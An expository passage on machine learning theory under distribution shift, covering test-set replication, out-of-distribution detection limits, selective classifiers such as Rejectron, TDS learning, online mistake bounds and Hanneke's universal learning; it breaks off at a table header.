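Worst-case theorems don't establish how large the effect is on ordinary data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, measured it using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. To keep the shift as small as possible, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could when they assembled a new test set, often called ImageNetV2. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set.

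The ranking of the classifiers was much more stable. Those that did well on the old test set generally did well on the new one, and an improvement on the old set came with a somewhat larger improvement on the new set. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of reusing the old test set had merely taught researchers to fit it.

Part of the drop came from how the new set was assembled. Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of the photographs by how often people agreed that a photograph showed its supposed subject, which they estimated from a limited number of judgements. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that noise in these estimates made the new set harder than intended, despite the care taken to reproduce the original source. After they corrected for this noise, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point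 drop remained unexplained.

Ben-David and colleagues examined larger shifts, using Amazon reviews. They trained programs to tell positive reviews from negative ones for one type of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. Each type had 1,600 labelled reviews. The programs made more errors when the estimated distance between the training product type and clothing was greater, so the distance was a useful guide to which source would transfer better. It was not useful for predicting the error rate itself, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

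They also studied a learner that obtains some labelled reviews of the new product type and trains on a weighted mixture of old and new. The old reviews can help when there are few new labels, but they introduce a bias that adding more old reviews can't remove. According to their theory, for figures close to those in the experiment, a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled new reviews does best to discard the old ones, even if it has an unlimited number of them.

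## Can a learner recognise unfamiliar cases and decline to answer?

A learner that has only seen a machine run below 40 degrees can answer "I don't know" when asked whether the machine is safe at 60. The difficulty is declining often enough to avoid mistakes, but not so often that the learner becomes useless. Some learners have to decide from their training data alone which later cases are too unfamiliar to answer. Theoretical results are much more encouraging for learners that can first look at a batch of unlabelled test cases.

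### Open space

Many classifiers have no way to decline. A program that separates dogs from birds with a single flat boundary puts every possible picture on one side or the other, including pictures of raccoons. Scheirer and colleagues, who introduced open-set recognition in 2013, called the danger open-space risk. Open space is everything far from the known examples of a class, and

open-space risk = open space that the rule assigns to the class ÷ all space that the rule assigns to the class,

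where both amounts are measured within some large region that contains the training examples.

Suppose the class is "safe", the region runs from −100 to 100 degrees, and open space is everything more than 6 degrees from the nearest safe reading. With safe readings at 12, 19, 27 and 38, open space is everything below 6 and above 44. The rule "safe above 10 degrees" assigns 90 degrees to the class, of which 56 are open space, so its risk is about 62%. The interval from 12 to 38 contains no open space, so its risk is zero. Scheirer and colleagues proposed that learners should minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the errors on the training data. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so the class occupies a slab instead of half of all space.

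Open-space risk measures volume, because nobody knows how probable the unfamiliar cases are. A rule with low risk can therefore still accept many unfamiliar cases if they fall close to familiar ones. Minimising the risk is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the error rate.

### When detection is impossible

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when such a guarantee is possible. In their set-up, the learner trains on cases from one source, then has to flag the unfamiliar cases in a mixture drawn from that source and another. During training it sees no unfamiliar cases and isn't told what share of the test cases they will make up. They call detection learnable if more training data can bring the error rate as close as desired to that of the best rule in the hypothesis class, at a speed that doesn't depend on the two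 sources.

If familiar and unfamiliar cases can come from any sources, detection isn't learnable for any hypothesis class worth considering, because the sources can overlap. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees and unfamiliar ones from 30 to 70. A reading of 35 could come from either source. The learner should accept it if 10% of test cases are unfamiliar, but flag it if 90% are. The training data contain no information about this percentage.

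Fang and colleagues proved that detection is often unlearnable even when the two sources have disjoint supports, meaning that no case can come from both. It remains unlearnable if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, includes for each case some rule that flags it, and puts no limit on how many cases a rule can accept. Suppose each rule accepts a single interval of readings, and familiar readings fall between 0 and 10 or between 30 and 40, with unfamiliar ones in the middle. No rule accepts all the familiar readings and flags all the unfamiliar ones, so the learner has to compromise, and the best compromise again depends on the unknown share of unfamiliar cases.

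In a closed world, a hypothesis class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but learning to detect unfamiliar cases can require a very large class. Fang and colleagues studied detection with disjoint supports, where familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. They found that, under mild conditions, when there are finitely many possible cases and one familiar category, detection is learnable only if the hypothesis class contains every rule except perhaps the one that flags everything. For a thermometer that shows whole degrees from 0 to 40, that means about 2.2 trillion rules. For standard fully connected neural networks, they proved that disjoint supports are enough to make detection learnable only if the number of possible cases is finite. They concluded that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

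#### Gaps too narrow to notice

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that a richer class of rules and more data do not guarantee that a learner can recognise unfamiliar cases. The learner may use any rule, knows the share α of unfamiliar cases in advance, and may take as much data as it needs, with the amount depending on the source (a non-uniform guarantee). Even so, for every learner there is a pair of sources with disjoint supports on which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α), which is 25% when half the test cases are unfamiliar.

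Suppose the log contains readings spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees. The unfamiliar readings might all be far outside that range, at 200 degrees, or they might all be at exactly 23.7 degrees, in a tiny gap left by the familiar source. The learner can collect only a limited amount of data, which probably won't reveal a sufficiently narrow gap. If the learner accepts 23.7, it could be wrong about every unfamiliar case. The same is true of every other temperature in the range, so to avoid this risk the learner has to flag nearly all of them, which makes it wrong about the familiar cases.

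Part of the problem is that the learner can't determine when it has enough data. It could accept readings within a small distance of logged ones and shrink that distance at a suitable pace as the log grows. Its errors would eventually become rare, whatever the gap, but it couldn't determine when that had happened. This method therefore doesn't meet Garov and Chaudhuri's definition, which requires the learner to stop by itself with a rule it can guarantee is accurate.

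### Assumptions that make detection possible

A learner can avoid accepting any unfamiliar case if it knows that unfamiliar cases always differ from familiar ones by some minimum distance. If that distance is more than one degree, for example, the learner can accept every reading within one degree of a logged one and flag the rest. It may wrongly flag some familiar readings, but it can estimate how many by checking readings it held back from the log, and keep logging more until the estimate is low enough.

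This guarantee is non-uniform, because the learner needs more data when the source spreads over a wider range. If that range also has a known limit, the guarantee becomes uniform. For example, we can divide readings from 0 to 40 degrees into 40 one-degree bins and treat each bin as a marble type in Valiant's urn. About 8,900 readings then give a 99% chance that the bins without a reading hold less than 1% of the familiar source. With ten measurements per case, each with the same range, the number of bins would exceed 10¹⁶, and the guarantee would require too many readings to be useful in practice.

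Garov and Chaudhuri found that smoothness can replace the minimum distance. Detection is again learnable non-uniformly if the supports are disjoint and the probability density of either source can change only gradually, at a known rate. It is learnable uniformly if the familiar source also has a known maximum range. A gradually changing density prevents the unfamiliar source from concentrating in a very narrow gap, while for the familiar source it means that few familiar cases lie close to an unfamiliar one.

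Knowing the shape of the familiar region is not always enough for a guarantee. If each case is a single measurement and the familiar ones fill an unbroken interval, the learner can accept everything between the lowest and highest training case, which gives a uniform guarantee. With several measurements, the natural equivalent of an interval is a convex region, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. But if nearly all familiar cases lie on the edge of a circle and the learner joins its training cases with straight lines, the enclosed area touches the edge only at those cases, so the learner rejects almost every later familiar case. Convexity and disjoint supports together therefore don't give even a non-uniform guarantee. A non-uniform guarantee is possible if the familiar source also has a density, which leaves no probability on the edge, but a uniform guarantee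 remains impossible even when the range is limited.

A finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee that a learner can detect unfamiliar cases, even if the class also contains a nearly perfect rule for every pair of sources. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that these two conditions together would be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a class of rules that each accept every reading in a range except one. This class has VC dimension 1 and contains the nearly perfect rules, but the argument about 23.7 degrees still applies.

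Garov and Chaudhuri's no-free-lunch theorem for detection rules out a uniform guarantee when the dimension is infinite, under a condition that lets probability move freely within each support. The dimension here is the size of the largest set of cases that the possible sources can divide in every way into familiar and unfamiliar. The proof resembles the one for ordinary learning. It uses 2N familiar cases and N unfamiliar ones, and the learner sees N training cases. At least N familiar cases remain unseen, and the learner can't distinguish them from the unfamiliar ones. It is wrong about at least half of the familiar cases if it flags everything it hasn't seen, and about all the unfamiliar ones if it accepts everything. For some pair of sources, its expected error rate is therefore at least the smaller of (1 − α)/2 and α, where α is the probability that a test case is unfamiliar.

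Detectors nevertheless work reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may have helpful properties, and Fang and colleagues' theory likewise supports detection when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in content and style. Such a difference is plausible between photographs of animals and drawings of furniture, but it is harder to rely on in an open world, because training data can't show that future unfamiliar cases will differ this clearly.

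### Unfamiliar cases with known answers

To avoid errors, a learner would do better to decline only where the rules that fit its data disagree, rather than whenever a case is unfamiliar. For the machine whose log has an unsafe reading at 37 degrees and a safe one at a lower temperature, a detector that flags 60 degrees as unfamiliar would make the learner decline to answer, even though it can already tell that 60 is unsafe.

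A selective classifier is a rule that may decline to answer. Goldwasser and colleagues trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Most of the later theory assumed a closed world. In 1988 Rivest and Sloan asked for learners that never make a mistake and rarely decline. Two years later Kivinen showed that learning rectangles to that standard takes an exponential number of examples, even when training and test cases come from the same uniform distribution.

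Goldwasser and colleagues tolerate a few errors instead, and in return they allow the test cases to come from anywhere. They call their model PQ learning, after the training source P and the test source Q. The learner receives labelled cases from P and unlabelled cases from Q. It then produces a rule and a set of cases on which it will use that rule, and refuses the rest. A learner PQ-learns a hypothesis class if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class,

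refusal rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

once it has enough examples, a number that may grow only polynomially as ε and δ shrink. The learner must also run in polynomial time.

It may seem odd to limit refusals on the training source, since users care about the test source. But no learner could promise to answer most test cases. If every reading in a new building is between 40 and 60 degrees, and the log stops at 40, an honest learner has to refuse them all. Requiring few refusals on P stops the learner from simply refusing everything. It also limits refusals on Q when the sources are similar:

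refusal rate on Q ≤ refusal rate on P + distance between P and Q.

The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of cases. In the hotter building, it is 10%. A PQ learner can bring its error rate there below the 5% floor and close to zero while refusing little more than 10% of the readings.

The definition counts wrong answers as a share of all test cases, including those the learner refuses. If the learner refuses 98% of test cases and has an error rate of 1%, half of the answers it gives may be wrong.

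#### The interval example

Intervals show why the unlabelled test cases are necessary, although the learner hardly needs these cases if the log contains some safe readings. It can then avoid all errors by declining to answer only for readings between its safe readings and the nearest unsafe ones.

Now suppose every reading in the log is unsafe. The machine's safe interval, if it has one, must fit between two neighbouring readings, but it could be in any of these gaps. Without further information, the learner can't rule out that all later readings will fall in that same gap. To be sure of avoiding errors, it would have to refuse every temperature that isn't in the log, including nearly every future reading from the old building.

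With a batch of unlabelled test readings, the learner can count how many fall into each gap. It refuses to answer for readings in any gap that holds more than, say, 50 of them, and answers "unsafe" everywhere else. The true safe interval lies inside one gap, so the learner makes at most 50 mistakes on the batch, however the readings were generated. It also refuses few readings from the old building, because they probably rarely fall in a gap that had no training readings.

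### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any class of finite VC dimension:

1. Choose a rule h from the class that makes as few mistakes as possible on the training data. If the true rule is in the class, h makes none.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training case, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test cases that the learner hasn't yet refused.
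3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, refuse every case on which they disagree, including future ones, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer everything that remains.

Suppose the log has unsafe readings at 3 and 8 and safe ones at 12, 19, 27 and 38, the test set has many readings up to 60, and h is the interval of safe readings from 12 to 38. The interval from just above 8 to 60 also fits the log, but it disagrees with h between 8 and 12 and between 38 and 60, so Rejectron refuses readings in both ranges. It then stops, because all intervals that fit the log agree on the remaining readings. For the machine with the unsafe reading at 37, Rejectron never refuses 60 degrees, because no safe interval that fits that log contains 60.

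The errors stay rare because the true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong about more than a share ε of the test cases it still answers, the true rule would disagree with it on every one of those errors, and the algorithm couldn't have stopped.

Refusals are also rare on the training source. Every candidate comes from a class of VC dimension d and agrees with h on all n training cases, so it disagrees with h on at most about d/n of the training source, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and together they refuse at most about d/(nε) of the training source. Lowering the limit on errors tenfold therefore raises the limit on refusals tenfold, and the two limits are equal at about √(d/n).

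In a closed world, the error rate falls like d/n without any refusals. With d = 2 and n = 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.01%, compared with 1% for Rejectron. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this gap in general, because for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which any learner's error and refusal rates add up to at least a constant times √(d/n).

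The full theorem gives weaker guarantees than these round figures. With the same d and n and 99% confidence, it guarantees an error rate of at most about 19% and a refusal rate of at most about 9.5% on the training source. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% takes around 11 million labelled cases and as many unlabelled ones. Guarantees of this kind are usually pessimistic, but the rate at which they improve with more data is inherent to the problem.

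A version of the guarantee covers test cases that don't come from any distribution. Even if an opponent who knows the training data, the rule h and the algorithm chooses every test case, Rejectron makes few errors on that test set. An ordinary selective classifier can't match this because it decides what to refuse before it sees the test set. If it answers even one case wrongly, the opponent can submit that case a thousand times. Rejectron uses the test set to decide what to refuse, so it can detect when many test cases fall in a region where the training data don't determine the answer.

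### Tests on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the approach on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, then ran two tests of 48,000 new images each. Half the images in each test came from the same source as the training images. In the first test, the rest were capitals. In the second, the rest came from an imaginary spammer who found one misclassified image for each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel slightly changed.

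The experiments used a simpler, one-round version of the algorithm that doesn't need labels to decide what to refuse. A second program was trained to tell training images from test images, and the method refused any image that this program clearly classified as a test image. With a suitable threshold, the method refused few ordinary letters in both tests and made few errors on the test images it answered. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier of the time, had an error rate of 0.81% in the test with capitals and 76.78% in the one with the spammer.

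Goldwasser and colleagues present these experiments as a proof of concept. They plotted the results for a range of thresholds, so the tests don't show how well the method would work if someone had to pick one in advance. Handwritten letters are also much simpler than the illegal images and lung scans that motivated the work.

### What the guarantee requires

PQ learning works for arbitrary test sources, but it still assumes that the correct answer to each case stays the same. If wear lowers the machine's upper limit to 30 degrees, Rejectron will keep answering "safe" at 35, because every rule that fits the old log classifies 35 as safe.

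The true rule must also be in the hypothesis class, or close to it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the best available rule has an error rate of up to η on both sources, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its refusal rate on P are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is about 3.5%, so a small flaw in the class can lead to a much larger error or refusal rate. Random mistakes in the training labels are less of a problem in principle, but Rejectron's guarantee then requires extra training cases. Their number grows with dn², which is 800 million for d = 2 and n = 20,000.

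The learner also needs to see all its test cases before it answers any of them. This is realistic when cases arrive in batches, or when late refusals are still useful. For example, if a hospital had trained a program on lung scans from before 2019, a cluster of refused scans might have shown doctors that a new disease was spreading, even if the refusals came weeks after the scans were taken.

Finally, the learner may refuse nearly all the new cases. Xu, who objects to excessive caution, would hardly count that as success. The refusals may also mainly affect particular groups of people. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where a training set under-represents some group, as in programs that classify faces by gender and do badly on darker skin. In such cases, collecting better data is preferable to refusing to answer for the under-represented group.

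### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron must repeatedly find the rule in a class that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled cases. For many classes, including rules with a single flat boundary (halfspaces), nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time when no rule fits perfectly. In 2024, Klivans and other researchers looking for faster algorithms proposed a less demanding model called testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning).

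A TDS learner may reject the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its rule must answer every case and have an error rate of at most ε on the test source. If training and test cases come from the same source, the learner must accept with high probability. In the hotter building, a TDS learner could reject a month of readings because 10% of them are above 40 degrees, while a PQ learner would have to answer most of the other 90%.

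A PQ learner can do the job of a TDS learner by estimating how many test cases it would refuse and rejecting the whole set if there are too many. In 2026 Klivans and colleagues proved the converse, which is surprising because TDS learning looks much easier. Any efficient TDS learner that works for all training sources can be turned into an efficient PQ learner for the same class.

If the TDS learner accepts the test set, the PQ learner can use its rule and refuse nothing. If it rejects, its decisions can be used to help tell test cases from training cases. The TDS learner would accept a batch of m training cases, but would tend to reject the batch as those cases were replaced one by one with test cases. At least one of these replacements must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 1/m of the total drop. If the rest of the batch is held fixed at that point, the learner's decision gives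 a slight hint about whether a single case came from the training source or the test source.

Klivans and colleagues combine many such hints to divide all possible cases into three kinds of region. In the first kind, the TDS learner accepts and provides a rule, which the PQ learner uses. The second kind contains almost only test cases. The PQ learner refuses to answer there, which adds few refusals on the training source. The third kind contains almost only training cases, so it doesn't matter what the PQ learner answers there.

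The conversion is efficient only in the theoretical sense that it takes polynomial time. The resulting program has a number of layers proportional to m² log(1/ε), which is in the millions when m = 1,000. The conversion is mainly useful for showing that a problem proved hard in one model is also hard in the other.

### How much computing time does it take?

Earlier work had linked PQ learning to the famous problem of learning DNF formulas efficiently, which Valiant raised when he introduced his theory in 1984. A DNF formula is a list of conditions joined by "or", where each condition joins simple facts by "and". For example, a machine might be unsafe if it is "hot and humid, or old and vibrating". Efficient PQ learning of single "and" conditions, or of halfspaces, would provide an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas. By the new equivalence, so would efficient TDS learning, even if all cases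 keep a clear margin from the boundary.

In a closed world, by contrast, learners can quickly find a halfspace that fits the data. This suggests that letting learners decline to answer solves the problem of scarce information but creates a problem of computing time, at least for learners that must handle every possible training source.

That argument is only as strong as the evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn. *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments* described the question as open, even when all cases are equally probable, despite intensive research. Klivans and colleagues still called it open in May 2026. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in late 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, requires exponential time in the worst case.

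The refutation leaves the question about DNF formulas open. It provides a faster method for 3-SAT, not an efficient way to learn, and the link between PQ learning and DNF formulas doesn't depend on the refuted hypothesis. As of early December 2026, no efficient learner for DNF formulas appears to have been published. A proof that none exists would also show that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved.

Two papers from November 2026 make an efficient learner look less likely. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) relies on the unproved assumption that learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations used in cryptography, is very hard to solve. It shows that, if the assumption is true, no polynomial-time PAC learner exists even for fairly small DNF formulas with short conditions, whatever form its hypothesis takes. Efficient PQ and TDS learning of halfspaces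 would then be impossible too.

*Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) needs no such assumption but covers fewer learners, namely those that work only from approximate averages over the data and never from individual examples. No such learner can efficiently learn all DNF formulas, even if the formulas never use "not" and all cases are equally likely. The best methods the paper cites for that setting take quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

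Stronger assumptions about the training source can remove the obstacle. Researchers have found efficient TDS learners for halfspaces when the training cases follow a bell curve or are uniformly distributed, with no assumption about the test cases. Another method is to let the learner request the correct answers to cases it chooses before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues prove that this makes halfspaces efficiently PQ-learnable for every training source.

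The learner uses its questions to locate the boundary very precisely, and answers only cases well clear of it. It then rescales the unanswered training cases so that a fair share of them are also clear of the boundary, and repeats this until few remain unanswered. It answers a test case if the case is clear of the boundary at any stage, and otherwise declines. It doesn't need to inspect the test cases in advance, because it can choose which cases to ask about instead of relying on the data it is given. An engineer could use this method by running a machine at chosen settings, but it wouldn't work with only old hospital records.

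## Can mistakes stop if the learner keeps learning?

A learner that trains once and then faces its test cases can't correct a false assumption that its training data never exposed. In online learning, training doesn't end. The learner predicts the answer to each case, then receives the correct answer before the next case arrives. Weather forecasting works like this, because the next day shows whether it rained. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (Hanneke, 2017) notes that this arrangement is demanding because someone has to keep supplying correct answers forever. In the machine example, an engineer would have to find out after every prediction whether the machine was safe to run at that temperature.

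A learner that keeps learning can sometimes do without the closed-world assumption. In the late 1980s, Nick Littlestone described online learning as a game in which an adversary chooses every case, knowing everything the learner has done so far. The cases need not come from any probability distribution, so Littlestone counted mistakes instead of measuring an error rate.

### At most 19 mistakes

Suppose the learner has a list of a million possible rules, and the true rule is on it. The halving algorithm keeps every rule that fits all the answers so far and predicts by majority vote among them. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) gives the standard proof that this limits the number of mistakes. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules voted for the wrong answer, and the learner discards them. After one mistake at most 500,000 rules are left,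 and after ten at most 976. After 19 mistakes there is only one, because 1,000,000 ÷ 2¹⁹ is about 1.9. The true rule always votes for the correct answer, so it must be the one that is left, and a 20th mistake is impossible. For any finite list H that contains the true rule,

number of mistakes ≤ log₂|H|.

This holds for any cases, in any order. The learner could spend a year on readings below 40 degrees, move with the machine to the hotter building, and still make at most 19 mistakes in the two buildings together. Unlike a learner trained only in the old building, it finds out the correct answers in the new one. A sufficiently restricted list of rules can therefore limit the number of mistakes even when the cases are unrestricted, provided the learner keeps receiving the correct answers.

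The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An adversary can present familiar cases for years before presenting a case that causes the next mistake. The learner can't rule out another mistake until all the surviving rules give the same answer on every case.

As in PAC learning, running time can be an obstacle, because a vote among all the rules on a very long list is impractical. Some classes of rules have a shortcut. For example, if the machine is safe above a single unknown temperature, the learner only has to remember the highest temperature known to be unsafe and the lowest known to be safe, and compare each new reading with their midpoint.

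If the true rule isn't on the list, the halving algorithm may discard every rule it has. A more forgiving learner halves a rule's weight after each mistake instead of discarding it, and predicts by picking a rule at random in proportion to the weights. A classic bound, which Hanneke restates in a more general form, then gives for a million rules

expected number of mistakes ≤ 1.39 × (mistakes of the best rule on the list) + 27.7.

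If the best rule makes 100 mistakes, the learner can expect to make at most about 166. The learner's mistakes stay in proportion to the best rule's, but they don't stop unless the best rule stops making mistakes.

### How many mistakes an adversary can force

Two lists of the same length can lead to very different numbers of mistakes. If exactly one of a machine's million settings is faulty, a learner that answers "safe" until it is wrong makes only one mistake. But if the machine is safe above one of a million possible limits, the adversary can force all 19 mistakes. Each time, it picks the temperature that splits the remaining limits as evenly as possible and declares the learner's answer wrong. This leaves 500,000 limits, then 250,000, and so on down to one.

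The Littlestone dimension measures this difficulty using trees of cases, in which each of a case's two possible answers leads to another case. A tree counts only if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives all the answers along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the number of levels in the deepest complete tree of this kind. An adversary with such a tree can force one mistake per level by always following the branch opposite to the learner's prediction.

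Littlestone also described a learner that never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) explains that the dimension is therefore exactly the best achievable mistake bound. For each new case, this learner divides the surviving rules into those that answer "safe" and those that answer "unsafe", and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, or of either group if they tie. If the surviving rules had dimension k, the two groups can't both have dimension k, because their trees could then be joined under the new case to make a tree with k + 1 levels. A wrong prediction eliminates the group the learner chose and leaves the other, which has dimension below k, so every mistake lowers the dimension by at least one.

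The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension and, for a finite class, at most log₂|H|. When the limit can be any real number, the class is still PAC learnable, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible limits and make an online learner wrong on every case.

To keep forcing mistakes, the adversary needs ever finer temperatures. If the limit is somewhere between 0 and 40 degrees, the range that remains after 20 mistakes is less than a ten-thousandth of a degree wide. A thermometer that shows thousandths of a degree can distinguish only about 40,000 limits, which caps the mistakes at 15, and one that shows millionths caps them at 25. The adversary also has to pick every case from the range where the limit could still lie, and there is no particular reason to expect natural cases to fall there. If the cases are i.i.d. instead,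 a suitable learner's expected number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of cases, for any class of finite VC dimension. The share of cases it gets wrong then approaches zero, although the mistakes may never stop.

### Mistakes that end without the learner knowing

A learner can also stop making mistakes when the list of rules is infinite, as long as the rules can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It predicts with the first rule on the list that fits every answer so far. Each mistake eliminates a rule that comes before the true one, so if the true rule is number k, the learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes. But it doesn't know k, so it can't bound its mistakes in advance, and it can't tell whether its current rule is the true one.

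E. Mark Gold formalized this kind of success in 1967. In his model, a learner receives an endless stream of sentences from an unknown language and guesses the language after each one. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. *A Study on Learnability for Rigid Lambek Grammars* stresses that nobody can know at any finite stage whether this has happened, because the next sentence might change the guess.

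Gold's learner has less information than an online learner. It sees only sentences that belong to the language and gets no feedback on its guesses. Suppose a machine has settings numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and is safe up to some highest setting. The learner sees a stream of safe settings that eventually includes all of them, and it can guess that the highest one seen so far is the maximum. Once the true maximum has appeared, the guess stays right, but the learner can't confirm it because it never sees a setting labelled "unsafe".

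If the collection also includes a machine on which every setting is safe, no learner can identify the safe settings of every machine in it. An adversary can show setting 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses that only setting 1 is safe, then include setting 2 until the learner guesses that the maximum is 2, then setting 3, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess at some stage, it fails on the machine for which that guess is correct. If it always does, the stream ends up including every setting while the learner keeps changing its guess, so it fails on the machine on which every setting is safe.

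A learner has difficulty correcting a guess that is too broad. If only the first ten settings are safe but the learner guesses that all of them are, no example of a safe setting will contradict the guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes the same point about languages. Every finite collection of languages can still be identified in the limit, but according to *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025), the results of Gold and Dana Angluin rule this out for the vast majority of collections.

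*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) relaxes the goal by letting the learner name up to k languages each time. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every list includes the right language. In the settings example, two guesses are enough: "safe up to the highest setting seen" and "always safe". One of them will eventually be right and stay right, though the learner still won't know which.

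### Learning whenever learning is possible

The halving algorithm's guarantee restricts which rules can be true but allows any sequence of cases. Hanneke instead allowed any true rule, except some that are too irregular for probability theory to handle, and asked which streams of cases still let a learner succeed. A learner succeeds if its long-run share of mistakes tends to zero, whatever the true rule is. The stream may be random or fixed, and it need not be i.i.d. or settle into any pattern.

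Hanneke compared three settings. An inductive learner sees the first n cases with their answers and must then use one rule for all later cases. A self-adaptive learner gets the same n answers but also sees the later cases as they arrive, without answers, and may revise its rule. An online learner is told the correct answer after every prediction. In the first two settings, the share of mistakes on later cases has to tend to zero as n grows.

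#### The condition on shrinking regions

For inductive and self-adaptive learners, the answer depends on how often the stream visits ever-smaller regions. Take any sequence of regions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each inside the one before, with no case that belongs to all of them. "Above 1 degree", "above 2 degrees", "above 3 degrees" is such a sequence, because every temperature eventually drops out. Let the long-run frequency of a region be

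μ(A) = lim sup of (number of the first t cases that fall in A) ÷ t, as t grows,

which is the highest level that the region's share of the cases keeps returning to. Hanneke's condition is that the expected value of μ(Aₖ) tends to zero as k grows, for every such sequence of regions.

A stream of temperatures that rises by one degree a day does not meet the condition. It eventually stays above any given level, so every region in the example has a frequency of 1. All i.i.d. streams meet the condition, and so do many streams whose frequencies never converge. Suppose a machine runs at 12 degrees for two readings, at 38 for the next six, at 12 for the next 18, and so on, with each stretch three times as long as the last. The share of readings at 12 degrees keeps swinging between about a quarter and three quarters. But any sequence of regions that shrinks to nothing eventually excludes both temperatures,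 so the condition holds, and a learner only has to memorise the answers for those two temperatures.

The condition is necessary. If it fails, all possible cases can be divided into a list of separate regions so that a share of the later cases keeps falling in regions the training data never reached, no matter how long training lasts. Suppose that share is 20% and a coin toss decides the one correct answer for each region. The learner is then wrong on half of those cases on average, so under some true rule its expected long-run error rate is at least 10%. Seeing the later cases without answers doesn't help, since the cases contain no information about the coin tosses.

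Hanneke proved that the condition is also sufficient. The inductive and self-adaptive settings therefore allow success on exactly the same streams, but they differ in whether one learner can succeed on all of them. Hanneke calls a learner that does so optimistically universal, because it assumes only that success is possible. Such a learner exists in the self-adaptive setting, but in the inductive setting it exists only if the possible cases can be listed one after another, in which case memorising is enough. For temperatures that can be any real number, every inductive learner fails on some stream that another inductive learner could handle.

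The nearest-neighbour rule succeeds on every i.i.d. stream but fails on some streams that satisfy the condition. Hanneke's example alternates between two kinds of period, which grow ever longer. In the first kind, low readings are common and typical. In the second, they are rare, and most come from a small set of exceptional temperatures with a different answer. If training ends in a period of the second kind, the nearest training example to almost any low reading will be an exceptional temperature, so the learner will be wrong about nearly all the typical low readings that come later. Hanneke says similar examples defeat most methods in common use.

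#### What the extra answers make possible

Online learners can succeed on more streams than inductive or self-adaptive learners can. Suppose a stream shows one setting once, a second setting twice, a third four times, a fourth eight times, and so on. An online learner that memorises answers can be wrong only when a setting first appears, so it makes at most 20 mistakes in the first 1,048,575 cases. An inductive or self-adaptive learner fails on this stream because almost every case after its training comes from a setting it has no answer for.

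If a fixed stream never repeats a setting and the answers follow no pattern, earlier answers don't help predict later ones. For any online learner on such a stream, some true rule makes it wrong at least half the time on average. Hanneke proved more generally that an online learner can succeed for every true rule only if, however we divide the possible cases into a list of regions, the number of regions the stream has visited after T cases grows more slowly than T.

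Learning can still succeed on some streams that never repeat. Exact temperatures drawn evenly and independently from 0 to 40 degrees practically never repeat, yet they satisfy even the stricter condition. The regions must be fixed before the temperatures are drawn. Most of the probability then lies in a limited number of them, so new readings mostly fall in regions the stream has already visited. The true rule is also fixed in advance, so it can't be tailored to the readings that turn up.

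Hanneke proved that the condition on regions is sufficient in special settings, such as when the possible cases can be listed, but could not prove it in general. Hanneke later offered $1,000 for settling whether it is sufficient in general and $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal online learner exists. Both prizes were for cases described by a fixed number of measurements. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) showed that both answers are yes.

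Blanchard's learner slightly modifies the nearest-neighbour rule. It predicts the answer of the closest past case, but deletes a case from memory after using it twice. The ordinary rule fails on some learnable streams because it can keep using a misleading case indefinitely, making a new mistake each time. Using more than one neighbour doesn't generally solve this. The ordinary rule is still a reasonable choice on better-behaved streams, and *Online Consistency of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (2024) proves that it succeeds on several kinds of non-i.i.d. stream.

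| Setting | What the learner sees after training | Streams that allow success | Does one learner succeed on all of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
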